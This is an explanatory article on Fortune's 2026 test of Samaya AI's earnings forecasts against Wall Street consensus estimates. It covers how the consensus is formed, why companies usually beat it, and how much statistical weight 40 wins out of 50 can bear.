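# Fortune's test of Samaya AI against Wall Street earnings estimates

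## What is an earnings estimate, and what does it mean to beat one?

In October 2026 Jeff John Roberts, an editor at *Fortune*, challenged the AI startup Samaya to predict the third-quarter results of 50 large companies before they reported. Samaya's forecast was closer to the reported figure than the average of Wall Street analysts' forecasts for 40 of the 50 companies (Roberts, 2026, *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street*).

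### What companies report

US public companies must publish their results every quarter. They file three quarterly reports a year on Form 10-Q and one annual report on Form 10-K, all with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. This requirement may loosen, because the SEC proposed in May 2026 to let companies report every six months instead (Hoang, Doerksen and colleagues, 2026, *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting for Public Companies Through New Form 10-S*). It was still a proposal in late November, when a group of professors argued in *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (Knowledge at Wharton, 2026) that the SEC had overstated the benefits and understated the harms.

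Investors look first at revenue and earnings per share (EPS). Revenue is what a company earned from its customers during the quarter, before subtracting any costs. EPS is the profit left after costs, divided by the number of shares. For example, if an invented company called Harrow Tools sells $500 million worth of drills in a quarter, makes a $50 million profit, and has 50 million shares, it earns $1.00 per share.

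Suppose Harrow also sells a warehouse that quarter, at a gain of $10 million. The standard US accounting rules (generally accepted accounting principles, or GAAP) count the gain, so Harrow's GAAP EPS is $1.20. Harrow's managers can also publish an "adjusted", or non-GAAP, EPS that leaves out whatever they regard as a one-off. Without the gain, that figure is still $1.00. According to *Earnings Insight* (Butters, 2026), a report from the data firm FactSet, all US public companies report GAAP EPS and many add an adjusted figure, but opinion on the practice is split. Supporters think the adjusted figure gives a truer picture of the day-to-day business. Critics say it has no standard definition, so companies can drop the items that make them look bad.

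The choice matters a lot in some quarters. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has historically reported only GAAP EPS. For the second quarter of 2026 it reported $9.11 when analysts had expected $2.88, because its profit included a gain of $98 billion, mostly on shares that it held and had not sold. A forecaster could have judged Alphabet's advertising business perfectly and still have missed by more than six dollars. NVIDIA had investment gains that quarter too, but its adjusted EPS left them out, and came to $2.22 against a GAAP figure of $2.46. (So adjusting does not always flatter a company. Chevron's adjusted figure was also the lower of its two, while Micron's was the higher.)

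### How forecasts become a consensus

These analysts mostly work for banks and brokerage firms. Each follows a limited set of companies, often in one industry, and publishes forecasts of their revenue and EPS for the employer's investing clients. Data firms collect these forecasts. One of the largest, LSEG (the London Stock Exchange Group), takes them from more than 18,000 analysts at over 950 firms and covers about 22,000 companies. FactSet, Zacks and Bloomberg run competing services.

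The consensus is the average of the forecasts that a data firm holds for a given company and quarter. The word is a bit misleading, since the analysts haven't agreed on a figure. They do tend to shift their forecasts towards one another's, the head of research at Zacks told Roberts (2026) for *Why companies’ earnings always seem to ‘beat’ consensus estimates*.

Two data firms can publish different average estimates for the same company. Say five analysts follow Harrow, and four of them forecast adjusted EPS of $1.00, $0.99, $1.02 and $0.99. The fifth published a forecast of $0.90 two months ago, before Harrow won a big contract, and has not updated it since. A data firm that averages all five gets $0.98. A data firm that excludes the stale forecast gets $1.00. If Harrow then reports $0.99, it beats the first firm's consensus but misses the second's.

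Data firms choose which forecasts to include in the consensus and how to weight them. According to Stockopedia's *About our estimates data*, once analysts start revising their forecasts after a major event, such as a merger or a profit warning, Refinitiv (now part of LSEG) drops the older forecasts, unless an analyst had already allowed for the event. It also drops any forecast made on a different basis from the majority. For example, analysts often disagree about whether restructuring costs are exceptional, and a forecast that includes them is for a different number from one that excludes them. LSEG also sells an alternative to the plain average that gives more weight to recent forecasts and to analysts with a good record. The date of the estimates matters too, because the consensus keeps changing until the company reports. S&P Global's *See market expectations more clearly with standardized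 global Estimates* describes a comparison with the estimates from the day before the report.

Data firms also adjust the *reported* figure. News stories about whether a company met its estimates usually rely on "street earnings", the data firm's version of the result, according to the University of Kansas's *Quality of street earnings improves when data providers limit analysts' discretion* (2022). The data firm alters the company's number to match the basis of the forecasts, which takes judgment and sometimes time. *Role of Data Providers as Information Intermediaries*, a study of more than 100,000 quarterly announcements between 1995 and 2011, found that the data firm First Call passed on about a fifth of them at least one trading day late, partly because it was making such adjustments. Another firm, Thomson Reuters, for years let analysts decide how to treat unexpected charges and gains.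 In 2009 it began immediately excluding those items itself, and its street earnings became a better guide to companies' future performance. When a forecast and the consensus are only a cent apart, which one is judged more accurate can depend on whose version of the "actual" number the scorer uses.

### Earnings season, and why share prices move

The big banks report their earnings a few weeks after each calendar quarter ends, and other industries soon follow. Investors call this period earnings season. In 2026, about 24% of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, had reported third-quarter results by October 23, according to EconoTimes' *S&P 500 EPS Beats Outnumber Revenue Beats as Earnings Upside Stays Modest* (2026). Two weeks later the share was 88%, according to MarketWatch's *Corporate America's profit numbers are just barely beating Wall Street's expectations* (2026).

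The earnings surprise is a company's reported earnings minus the consensus estimate. Share prices react to the surprise because they already reflect what investors expect. If everyone expects Harrow to earn $1.00 a share and it does, investors have no new reason to buy or sell. If it earns $1.05, they learn that the business is doing better than they thought, and they will probably expect more of it in later quarters too. The link between earnings and share returns is well established, and Ball and Brown (1968), one of the founding papers of modern accounting research, found that the two were correlated.

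Share prices typically move by only a few percent around an earnings surprise. Butters calculated in August 2026 that, over the previous five years, shares in S&P 500 companies with a positive surprise rose by an average of 1.0% between two days before the report and two days after it, while shares in those with a negative surprise fell by 3.0%. In the third-quarter season the average fall after a miss was only 1.1%. Individual companies' shares can fall much further. In October 2023 Tesla reported adjusted EPS of $0.66 against a consensus of $0.70, and its shares fell 16.5% in the days around the report (FactSet, *Earnings Insight*, 2023).

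The four cents probably didn't do all of that, because a company publishes many numbers at once and often gives guidance, its own public forecast of its results, on the same day. In *Explaining firms’ earnings announcement stock returns using FactSet and I/B/E/S data feeds*, Lawrence, Hand and colleagues (2021) found 13 surprises that reliably help to explain how share prices move when companies report. The surprise in guidance for the next quarter's sales was the most important, the surprise in the quarter's own sales came second, and the EPS surprise came fourth. So EPS matters to the share price, but someone who knew it in advance would still be missing much of what moves the price.

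### Two meanings of "beat"

In the financial press, a company "beats" when it reports more than the consensus. These company beats are routine. Of the S&P 500 companies that had reported by early November 2026, 84% beat on EPS, and the consensus has a known tendency to be too low. Samaya's 40 out of 50 counts forecast wins, the cases where its forecast was closer to the reported figure than the consensus was. That 80% therefore measures something different from the 84%, although the percentages are similar.

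Either kind of beat can happen without the other. The table shows this with several possible results for Harrow, whose consensus is $1.00. The errors are absolute, meaning the difference between the forecast and the reported figure, regardless of which is higher.

| Harrow reports | AI forecast | Error of the $1.00 consensus | Error of the AI forecast | Company beat? | Forecast win? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
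| $1.05 | $1.20 | $0.05 | $0.15 | Yes | No |
| $0.95 | $0.97 | $0.05 | $0.02 | No | Yes |
| $1.05 | $1.08 | $0.05 | $0.03 | Yes | Yes |

In the top row Harrow has a good quarter, and the AI guesses the direction correctly but overdoes it. In the middle row Harrow disappoints the market and the AI does well precisely because it saw the disappointment coming. (Verizon's revenue went this way in *Fortune*'s test.)

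A forecast F beats the consensus C when it is closer to the actual figure A, or |F − A| < |C − A|. If the consensus for Harrow is $1.00 and the company reports $1.05, every forecast above $1.00 and below $1.10 wins. A forecast of $1.01 counts as much as a perfect $1.05, while any forecast on the wrong side of the consensus, such as $0.99, loses. A tally of wins therefore mostly measures how often the forecaster picks the correct side of the consensus, and gives very little information about how accurate the forecasts were.

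That requires the size of the errors, and absolute errors are hard to compare between companies. An error of five cents is large for Harrow but tiny for Micron, which reported adjusted EPS of $25.11 in the second quarter of 2026. The usual solution is to use the percentage error, which is the absolute error divided by the reported figure, ignoring any minus sign. When Harrow reports $1.05, the consensus is off by $0.05 ÷ $1.05, or 4.8%, and the forecast of $1.20 is off by 14.3%. For Micron, a five-cent error would be 0.2%. The choice of measure never changes which forecast is more accurate for a single company, because both errors are divided by the same number, but it can change the ranking when errors are averaged over many companies.

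Percentage errors can also mislead, because they become very large when the reported figure is close to zero. Warner Bros. Discovery reported EPS of $0.06 for that same quarter, when analysts had expected a loss of $0.14. The consensus was off by 20 cents, a percentage error of 333%. A few companies like that can distort an average. Published surprises are normally a percentage of the estimate, while these errors are a percentage of the reported result, so the two figures can differ widely. Alphabet's $9.11 was 216% above the consensus, but the consensus had a percentage error of 68%.

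### Language models, in brief

Software that forecasts earnings from documents usually relies on a language model, a program that takes in text and computes what is likely to come next. Its developers train it on an enormous amount of writing, adjusting its billions of internal numbers a little at a time so that its predictions improve. To continue a bank's quarterly report sensibly, a model must have learned something about what banks earn and why, and models trained at this scale do learn a good deal about this. The same program can then summarize a filing, answer questions about it, or estimate next quarter's revenue.

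A model's knowledge cutoff is the date its training data ends. A model with a cutoff at the end of June 2026 has no news of Harrow's third quarter in its training data, so anyone who wants a forecast has to supply newer documents or give the model a way to search for them. The cutoff also matters when testing a model on past quarters, because results reported before the cutoff may already be in its training data.

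Post-training is further training, done after a model's general training, to make it better at particular tasks. Developers use it to turn a program that only continues text into an assistant that follows instructions. For earnings, a developer could show the model only the documents that existed before each of thousands of past quarterly reports, and adjust it towards the forecasts that turned out to be closest to the reported results.

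## How was Fortune's test run, and what did it find?

### The challenge

Samaya sells AI research software to banks, hedge funds and other professional investors, and raised $43 million in 2025. Customers use the software to ask questions about company filings and earnings call transcripts, or to run AI agents that research a company and cite their sources. Earnings forecasting seems to be more of a research project than a product for Samaya. In late November 2026, its home page didn't offer earnings forecasts for sale, though it linked to research on improving language models' earnings forecasts.

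In October, Samaya told Roberts, who edits *Fortune*'s coverage of finance and crypto, that it could predict earnings more accurately than the analysts. Roberts invited Samaya's chief executive, Maithra Raghu, to prove it, and she agreed.

*Fortune* and Samaya chose the 50 companies together. All of them reported earnings between October 26 and November 5. They came from ten sectors, including health care, energy and IT, and included Coca-Cola and the online used-car seller Carvana.

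Samaya forecast either EPS or revenue for each company, whichever was more important for that company. It supplied each forecast at least a day before the company reported. The forecast went into a spreadsheet next to Bloomberg's consensus, and the reported figure was added when it came out.

### The results

Samaya won on the first four companies to report and lost on the next two, PayPal and S&P Global (which itself sells consensus estimates). It won 36 of the remaining 44, for a total of 40 wins and 10 losses. Roberts writes that most of the wins were by a considerable margin.

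The table gives the numbers for four wins and one loss. The percentages are errors as a share of the reported figure.

| Company | Measure | Samaya | Consensus | Reported | Samaya's error | Consensus error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon | Revenue | $34.52bn | $34.77bn | $34.31bn | $0.21bn (0.6%) | $0.46bn (1.3%) |
| UPS | Adjusted EPS | $1.65 | $1.62 | $1.69 | $0.04 (2.4%) | $0.07 (4.1%) |
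| Palantir | Revenue | $2.30bn | $2.18bn | $2.31bn | $0.01bn (0.4%) | $0.13bn (5.6%) |
| Permian Resources | EPS | $0.69 | $0.625 | $0.69 | $0 (0%) | $0.065 (9.4%) |
| Yum Brands | EPS | $1.42 | $1.49 | $1.56 | $0.14 (9.0%) | $0.07 (4.5%) |

The UPS row uses earnings of $1.69 a share, not the $1.67 in *Fortune*'s article. UPS reported $1.69, according to both BNN Bloomberg's *UPS raises annual forecasts as higher-margin parcels drive quarterly profit beat* (2026) and Post & Parcel's *UPS Q3 reveals "premium growth and greater network efficiency"* (2026), which reproduces the company's announcement. The $1.67 may be a mistake or a data firm's own version of the result. Samaya's estimate is three cents closer than Wall Street's with either figure, but both errors are two cents larger with $1.69.

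UPS also shows why the forecast and the result have to be on the same basis. Its GAAP EPS was $1.37, after $0.32 a share of net charges that the adjusted figure leaves out, mostly reorganization costs and a write-down in its supply chain division. Mistakenly scoring the two forecasts against $1.37 would have made the consensus look more accurate, with an error of 25 cents against Samaya's 28.

A phone company's revenue barely changes from one year to the next, so the small errors on Verizon are easier to judge against its growth. Verizon's revenue grew 1.5% from the same quarter of 2025, while the consensus implied growth of about 2.9% and Samaya's forecast implied about 2.1%. Analysts expected nearly twice the growth that Verizon achieved. Samaya's forecast was also too high, but its error was less than half as large.

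The shortfall came from phone sales. Revenue from mobile and broadband service rose 2.9%, but equipment revenue fell 9.0%. Verizon attributed the drop mainly to customers keeping their phones longer and to its own decision to spend less on subsidizing new ones. The forecast alone doesn't show whether Samaya's model produced a lower number because of either factor or for some unrelated reason.

In all four of these wins, Samaya's forecast was on the correct side of the consensus and didn't overshoot the result. For UPS, it covered three of the seven cents between the consensus and the reported figure, and for Verizon, a little over half of the gap. For Palantir, which makes data-analysis software, it covered nearly all of the gap, and for the oil and gas producer Permian Resources, it was exactly right.

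Samaya did worse than the consensus on Yum Brands, the owner of KFC and Taco Bell. The consensus was seven cents too low, and Samaya's forecast was seven cents lower still, so its error was twice as large. Samaya's forecasts for Yum and Verizon were both below the consensus, which shows that it wasn't just taking the consensus and adding a little to it.

### Where the consensus was closer

Samaya also lost on Amazon and Google, which both reported less revenue than analysts expected. Roberts says it lost on "the degree to which" the two companies would fall short, which suggests that it predicted both shortfalls but greatly overestimated them. If so, Samaya got the direction right but earned no credit for it under the scoring.

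Raghu told Roberts that the consensus typically beat Samaya on very big companies, which attract a lot of private research. Most of that research wasn't in Samaya's training material, which came from public sources such as filings and news reports.

Amazon and Google fit this account, but Yum Brands fits it less well, because it is a much smaller company than Verizon, where Samaya won comfortably. Size could also matter apart from private research, because very big companies tend to have more analysts following them, and averaging more forecasts cancels out more of the individual mistakes. If every analyst is typically off by ten cents, and their mistakes are unrelated, the average of ten forecasts will typically be off by about three cents and the average of forty by about one and a half. In practice analysts make many of the same mistakes, so the gain is smaller. On that view, the consensus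 for Amazon is harder to beat than the consensus for Permian Resources, and would be even if Samaya had read every analyst note on Amazon.

Raghu's explanation also came after the results were in, and ten losses are few enough that several explanations could fit them. Sorting the spreadsheet's 50 companies by the number of analysts who follow them could show whether the losses are concentrated among the most widely followed companies, but the spreadsheet doesn't appear to be public.

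### How good was the design?

The best thing about the test is that Samaya made its forecasts in advance. Most claims about AI forecasting rest on backtests, in which a model forecasts quarters that are already over. Backtests are prone to lookahead bias, which occurs when a forecast draws on information from after the events it is supposed to predict, such as results in a language model's training data. *Fortune*'s test avoids this problem because no model could have had access to Verizon's third-quarter results a day before Verizon published them.

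A journalist's involvement also makes the test more credible. A startup that tests itself in private can run several versions of its model and publish only the best one, or quietly drop the companies it forecast badly. Samaya had to give its forecasts to Roberts, who was free to publish the failures and did publish several. Bloomberg's consensus was also a fair comparison, because it is a standard benchmark for professional investors and Samaya had no say in what it contained.

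However, Samaya had a say in which companies were on the list. Roughly 320 companies in the S&P 500 alone reported in the two weeks after October 23, so there were many to choose from. A firm that builds a forecasting model usually knows from testing where the model does well, so even a few suggestions from Samaya could have tilted the list in its favor.

An extreme case shows how much the choice of companies could matter. If each side picked 25, and Samaya picked only companies where it was certain to win and did no better than a coin flip on *Fortune*'s, it would win 37 or 38 of the 50. There's no evidence that anything like this happened, and no forecaster is ever that certain. Spreading the list over ten sectors would also have made it harder to favor Samaya. But it's unclear who proposed which names, and drawing the 50 at random from all the companies due to report would have removed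 this doubt with almost no effort.

The choice of one metric per company raises a similar worry. Samaya's win on Verizon was for revenue, and it could have lost on an EPS forecast for the same quarter. Verizon missed the consensus estimate for revenue but beat it for profit, with adjusted EPS of $1.31 against an expected $1.27, according to FinancialContent's *Verizon (NYSE:VZ) misses Q3 2026 revenue estimates* (2026).

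It also isn't obvious that revenue was the more important number for Verizon that day. The shares rose 1.4% right after the announcement, despite the revenue miss. Investors may have cared more about the profit, the 406,000 phone customers Verizon added, or its decision to raise its guidance. Reasonable people could pick either metric, so it matters who picked and when. If Roberts fixed the metrics before seeing any forecasts, the choice isn't a concern, but if Samaya chose them after comparing its own numbers with the consensus, it could have picked whichever looked safer. It isn't clear which is closer to what happened.

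It's also unclear when Bloomberg's consensus went into the spreadsheet. Samaya had to deliver its forecasts at least a day ahead, but the consensus keeps changing until a company reports. Suppose the consensus for Harrow Tools, the invented company from earlier, is $1.00 on October 20, and analysts raise it to $1.03 by October 28. Samaya forecasts $1.02 that day, and Harrow reports $1.05. Samaya beats the old consensus by two cents but loses to the new one by a cent, so using an early consensus would have made Samaya look more accurate. The analysts could instead have had the advantage if Samaya sent in all 50 forecasts before October 26 and the spreadsheet used the consensus from the day before each report. They would then have had up to ten extra days of news, including the results of other companies in the same industries.

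Roberts acknowledges that the experiment was "a small sample over a single earnings period", but argues that it could have large implications for investors, companies and analysts. The single period may be a bigger limitation than the small sample. Fifty companies reporting within two weeks of each other are affected by the same economy, and if it does better than analysts expected, many of them will beat the consensus together. A model that happened to be a bit more optimistic than the analysts that autumn would then beat them on many companies by making one correct call. Testing 200 companies in the same two weeks wouldn't fix this, but repeating the test with 50 companies in each of the next four quarters would help a lot. Three days later, Roberts retold the result in a newsletter without the caveat and called the outcome "not surprising".

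The headline score is a count of wins, so a narrow win and a large one count the same. Samaya beat the consensus on Verizon and UPS but lost on Yum Brands, and that miss was large enough to bring its average percentage error across the three companies to 4.0%, against 3.3% for the consensus. When Palantir and Permian Resources are included, Samaya's average error is 2.5% and the consensus's is 5.0%. Roberts singled out several of these five companies because their results were striking, so neither average is a guide to the other 45.

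An average over all 50 would measure the forecasts' accuracy much better. Anyone with the spreadsheet could calculate it quickly, but no such figure seems to be public. Roberts's remark about considerable margins suggests that the average would favor Samaya, unless a few of the ten losses were much worse than the one on Yum.

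## Why does the Wall Street consensus usually come in too low?

### How often companies beat, and by how much

If the consensus were as likely to be too high as too low, about half of companies would beat it each quarter. Over the past five years, an average of 78% of S&P 500 companies have beaten it on EPS. In the season of *Fortune*'s test the share was 84% by mid-November, according to MarketWatch's *Profit surprises are normalizing* (2026). Some quarters are much worse. For the last quarter of 2025 Butters counted only 73%, but by the second quarter of 2026 the share was up to 87%. (A forecaster who leaned slightly above the consensus on every company would therefore usually be on the correct side of it.)

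Revenue beats are less common than earnings beats. The five-year average share of companies beating revenue estimates is 70%, and the share was 77% in the second quarter of 2026. For the third quarter, it was 66% by October 23, but Prior (2026), in *S&P 500 Q3 Earnings On Track For +28.9% Growth*, gives 75.1% for the 454 companies that had reported by November 13. Prior's EPS figure for the same companies is 82.4%, a little below FactSet's. Prior's figures may use a consensus from a data firm other than FactSet, which could account for some of the apparent rise in revenue beats.

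The amount by which companies beat estimates varies far more than the share of companies that beat them. In the second quarter of 2026, S&P 500 companies together earned 26.5% more than analysts expected, the largest surprise since FactSet began tracking it in 2008. In the third quarter they earned only 2.7% more, which MarketWatch noted would be the smallest surprise since the end of 2022. The five-year average is 7.5%. The share of companies that beat estimates barely changed between the two quarters.

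A few very large companies can greatly change the total, because it adds up dollars of profit. Butters calculated that the second-quarter surprise falls to 10.8% without Alphabet and Amazon, which both had huge investment gains that quarter. One-off gains inflated some smaller companies' surprises too. Nike reported EPS of $0.72 when analysts expected $0.12, but $0.52 came from tariff refunds that Nike expected to receive. Without them, Nike would have earned $0.20, which still beats the consensus. JPMorgan Chase also beats it after subtracting its gains. So one-off gains explain a lot about the size of that quarter's surprises, but much less about why so many companies beat the consensus.

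### How companies lower the target

Analysts have a reputation for being too optimistic, which is accurate for their longer-range forecasts. *Experts' earning forecasts* found that forecasts for US, European, British and Japanese companies from 1987 to 2004 were too high on average. The bias was small in the mid-1990s and large during the internet bubble, and it shrank as each earnings announcement approached.

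The consensus can be too high on average even when most companies beat it. If nine companies beat it by a cent each and a tenth misses by 30 cents, the consensus was too high by an average of about two cents, but 90% of the companies beat it. This can easily happen in practice, because companies occasionally have disasters that nobody forecast.

The usual explanation for the beats is that companies talk analysts down before they report, a pattern researchers call the walk-down. Suppose that in July analysts expect Harrow Tools to earn $1.08 a share in the third quarter. Harrow's managers privately expect about $1.05 but can't be sure, so they publish guidance of $0.97 to $1.01. Most analysts then cut their forecasts to around $1.00, because they know the managers can see orders and costs that outsiders can't. In October Harrow reports $1.05, and reporters write that it beat expectations by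 5%, without mentioning that it fell short of the $1.08 analysts expected in July.

Company guidance can be low without anyone lying, because a cautious manager may prefer to publish a number that the company is 80% likely to exceed. If every company did that and analysts copied the guidance, about 80% of companies would beat the consensus. Managers have good reason to be cautious, since over the past five years a miss has cost shareholders about three times as much as a beat has earned them.

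The practice is old. Roberts retells a story from a 1997 *Fortune* article titled "Learn to play the Earnings Game (and Wall Street will love you)". A couple of years before the article, Bill Gates and Steve Ballmer, then Microsoft's chief executive and head of sales, gave analysts a gloomy presentation. Rick Sherlund, an analyst at Goldman Sachs, ran into them outside and congratulated them on scaring everyone, and Gates and Ballmer gave each other a high five.

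The 1997 article also pointed out that the companies at the top of *Fortune*'s Most Admired list, including Microsoft, Coca-Cola and Intel, had each missed the consensus in fewer than five of the previous 20 quarters. That success rate of at least 80% must have looked impressive then, but it is roughly what the average S&P 500 company manages now.

The two executives' high five shows what they wanted, but not how far they moved the forecasts. Matsumoto tried to measure this in *Management's Incentives to Avoid Negative Earnings Surprises* (2002) by using companies' earlier earnings to estimate what analysts would have forecast without guidance. A forecast well below the estimate suggests that the company talked it down. The companies most likely to avoid a miss included those with many short-term institutional shareholders, who are quick to sell after bad news. Matsumoto concluded that companies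 avoided misses partly by guiding forecasts down. The estimate is the weak point, because analysts may also make an unexpectedly low forecast as an honest reaction to bad news.

Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki found in *The Walk-down to Beatable Analyst Forecasts* (2004) that the walk-down was most pronounced where the company issued new shares, or its executives sold their own, after the earnings announcement. Sellers want a high share price when they sell, and beating the consensus shortly beforehand helps.

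Some of this link might arise because a company doing unexpectedly well is likely to beat the consensus and may also choose that moment to sell shares. But analysts should then be raising their forecasts as the good news comes in, and these forecasts were falling. I find it hard to think of an innocent explanation for both the link and the falling forecasts.

 

Both papers rely mostly on data from before 2000, when the SEC adopted Regulation Fair Disclosure. The rule bars companies from privately giving important information to selected analysts, so companies now normally give guidance in press releases and on public calls. Roberts writes that investor relations teams still nudge analysts towards targets the company can beat.

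The walk-down doesn't describe 2026 very well, though. That spring, analysts made their largest increases to quarterly EPS estimates in five years, according to a headline listed alongside FactSet's *S&P 500 Reporting Highest Revenue Growth Since 2022* (2026). By autumn, they were raising estimates for a third straight quarter (FactSet, 2026). For the third quarter, Butters counted 70 companies with positive EPS guidance (above the consensus at the time) and 41 with negative guidance (below it). Company beats were more common than usual, whereas they should have become rarer if falling forecasts were the main reason for them.

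Rising forecasts are evidence against a walk-down, but companies could still have been holding expectations down with cautious guidance. If analysts expect Harrow to earn $0.95, its managers can publish guidance of $0.98 while privately expecting $1.05. FactSet would count that as positive guidance, analysts would raise their forecasts, and Harrow would still comfortably beat the new forecasts.

### How companies raise the result

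A company that is about to miss by a cent per share can also try to raise its reported profit. Accounting rules leave managers some room for judgment, for example in estimating how many customers will fail to pay their bills. If Harrow sets aside $500,000 less for unpaid bills, its profit before tax rises by the same amount, or one cent for each of its 50 million shares. It can also put off an advertising campaign until the next quarter. Researchers call this earnings management. It leads companies to beat analysts' forecasts even when those forecasts are fair estimates of what the companies would otherwise have earned.

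Matsumoto also used accruals, the part of profit that comes from accounting entries rather than cash received or paid, to test whether companies managed their earnings up. Unusually high accruals can be a sign that managers have made overly favorable accounting estimates. The results suggested that companies both managed their earnings up and guided forecasts down.

The lower beat rate for revenue fits this account. Managers can reach an EPS target by adjusting many costs or choosing what to leave out of adjusted EPS, but they have fewer ways to produce extra sales at the end of a quarter. Still, 70% of companies beat revenue estimates in an average quarter, so earnings management can't be the whole explanation.

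Utilities are an exception. In the second quarter of 2026, 48% of them beat revenue estimates, about what an unbiased consensus would produce, compared with 95% of health care companies. This is possibly because a utility's sales depend heavily on the weather, which its managers can't control or give analysts guidance about. But this is only one quarter for one small sector, and mild weather alone could have lowered the figure.

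### Why analysts don't correct for it

An analyst who notices that Harrow has beaten its guidance by a nickel for eight quarters in a row could forecast a nickel above the guidance. Two recent studies suggest that analysts don't add enough. Both use Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. A contract that pays $1 and trades at $0.71 implies that traders see about a 71% chance of the event. LeCompte explains in *Prediction Markets Are Better than Humans as Earnings Analysts?* that Polymarket's earnings contracts are bets on whether a company will beat the analyst consensus, which is fixed when the contract opens.

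In *Financial Prediction Markets*, Gómez-Cram, Guo, Jensen and Kung compared the prediction market with analysts. They treated a forecast published while a contract was open as predicting a beat if it was above the contract's fixed consensus. On this measure, analysts expected a beat for 56% of the contracts, while 74% of the companies beat. Analysts were right about 62% of the contracts. The market was right about 68% of them a week before the announcement and 77% the day before.

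Someone who predicted a beat every time would have been right 74% of the time, more often than the analysts or, a week ahead, the market. The analysts therefore erred mostly by expecting too few beats, which they could have corrected without knowing anything about any particular company.

Rabetti, Shao and Zhang found an even larger gap in a 2026 paper. Companies in their sample beat estimates 75.9% of the time, while the analyst consensus implied a rate of only 43.9% (FitzGerald, 2026, *Companies Beat Earnings 75.9% of the Time*). For companies with long streaks of beats, the market's predictions were more accurate, but the analysts' were less accurate. Streaks are public information, so analysts could have learned from them as easily as the traders did, which makes incentives a more likely cause than ignorance.

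City AM's *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* reports that Polymarket only introduced these contracts in September 2025, so both studies cover a short period in which profits were growing fast. They also score analysts on whether their forecasts fell on the right side of the consensus, which analysts weren't trying to predict. A forecast one cent on the wrong side counts as wrong, even if it is very close to the result.

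One incentive is access to management. FitzGerald writes that analysts need this access for their work and risk losing it if they publish very pessimistic forecasts. On its own, this would make forecasts too high. It helps to explain a low consensus only if managers want analysts to be enthusiastic about the company's future but cautious about the next quarter. An analyst who ignores Harrow's guidance and forecasts $1.06 is being optimistic about the business, but is also setting an estimate that is harder for Harrow to beat.

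Rabetti, Shao and Zhang also found that the bias was stronger in years when companies issued shares, and one explanation of this has the same problem. FitzGerald points out that banks compete for the fees from selling those shares, which makes optimistic research valuable to them, but that should push forecasts up. The explanation that fits Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki's results works better here. A company about to sell shares wants a low target, and its analysts have reasons to go along with it.

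Analysts also worry about their careers. The head of research at Zacks told Roberts that analysts move towards one another's forecasts even when they have a strong view of their own, because "there is safety in numbers". An analyst who is wrong along with 20 others has an easy excuse that an analyst who is wrong alone doesn't have.

In *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting* (2005), Clement and Tse classed a revised forecast as bold if it was above both the analyst's own previous forecast and the consensus, or below both, and as herding otherwise. For example, if an analyst's last forecast for Harrow was $1.04 and the consensus is $1.00, a new forecast of $1.06 is bold and one of $1.02 is herding. Bold forecasts were more accurate. They came more often from analysts who were experienced, had a good record or worked for a large firm, which fits the idea that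 analysts with less secure reputations stay close to the crowd.

Herding keeps the consensus near where it already is, so it can't make the consensus too low by itself. If guidance has pulled the consensus for Harrow down to $1.00, and several analysts who privately expect $1.06 publish $1.02, the consensus hardly moves.

Analysts tend to err in the same direction. If ten analysts made independent forecasts, each as likely to be too high as too low, actual earnings would fall outside their whole range about once in 500 quarters. *Are All Experts Equally Good?* (2018) covers 434,255 forecasts for 10,776 reports by S&P 500 companies, and earnings fell outside the range about a quarter of the time. One possible reason is herding, in which analysts move their forecasts closer to one another's. But analysts also read the same filings and hear the same guidance, so they would make many of the same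 mistakes even if they never looked at one another's forecasts.

### Old forecasts in a good year

The consensus can also be too low because it includes old forecasts, like the $0.90 forecast for Harrow from before its big contract. Stale forecasts have this effect only when the recent news is good. If Harrow had lost a contract instead, the old forecast would have been too high and pulled the average up. During a walk-down, stale forecasts raise the consensus and make it harder to beat, because the oldest forecasts are the highest.

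In 2026 the news was mostly good, so stale forecasts probably lowered the consensus. Even analysts who update often may move too slowly when profits are rising fast. Oil companies were among the biggest sources of positive surprises in the third quarter, after the war in Iran pushed up the price of crude. The oil price is public, and analysts had weeks after the quarter ended to put it into their forecasts. Some of the surprise may have come from figures that are harder for outsiders to see, such as each company's production or refining earnings. But slow updating seems a more natural explanation than oil executives talking down their prospects while the price of oil was in the news every day.

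## Could luck or a simple correction to the consensus produce 40 wins in 50?

### If every company were a coin toss

A forecaster with no skill would still win some of these contests. Suppose Samaya had a 50% chance of getting closer than the consensus on each company, and no result affected any other. It would then win 25 of the 50 on average. The binomial formula gives the chance of at least k wins in n tries, when each try succeeds with probability p:

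P(at least k wins) = Σ (from i = k to n) [n! / (i! (n − i)!)] × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

The part in square brackets counts the ways to spread i wins over n companies, and the rest is the probability of each one. When p is 50%, every sequence of wins and losses is equally likely, so it's enough to count them. There are about 1,126 trillion possible sequences for 50 companies, and 13.4 billion of them have 40 or more wins, so the chance is about 1 in 84,000.

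Samaya approached Roberts, and a startup with poor results in private presumably wouldn't have. This kind of selection can make luck look like skill, but it would take a huge number of startups to explain this result. If 1,000 firms with no skill had each taken the same challenge, the chance that any of them reached 40 wins would be about 1.2%.

Samaya's 80% is also only an estimate of its long-run win rate. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of long-run rates that fit the result reasonably well. One way to find it is to keep every rate p for which the observed 80% lies within 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/50). At a rate of 67%, the standard error is about 6.6 percentage points, so 80% is about 1.96 standard errors away and 67% is the lower limit. The same calculation gives an upper limit of about 89%.

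### Fifty companies in one economy

Both calculations treat the 50 results as independent, but the companies operate in the same economy, so one correct prediction about that economy could have produced many of the wins.

Statisticians describe this with a correlation, r, between any two results. A correlation of 0.05 sounds negligible. For fair coins, it means that a win on one company raises the chance of a win on another from 50% to 52.5%. But 50 companies form 1,225 pairs, and the small correlations add up. They make the total number of wins vary more from season to season, as it would if there were fewer companies. The equivalent number of independent companies is:

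n / (1 + (n − 1)r) = 50 / (1 + 49 × 0.05) ≈ 14.5

Winning 80% of about 15 independent contests means winning 12, and a fair coin does at least that well about once in 57 tries. That's still unlikely, but much more likely than 1 in 84,000. The confidence interval widens to between 54% and 93%. With a correlation of 0.1, the 50 results are worth only about 8.5 independent ones, and the interval widens to between 46% and 95%, which includes the 50% expected from a fair coin.

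The 0.05 is an illustration, and one season isn't enough to determine the real figure. If a shared event helped Samaya on all 50 companies at once, the results would look the same as a more skilled forecaster's.

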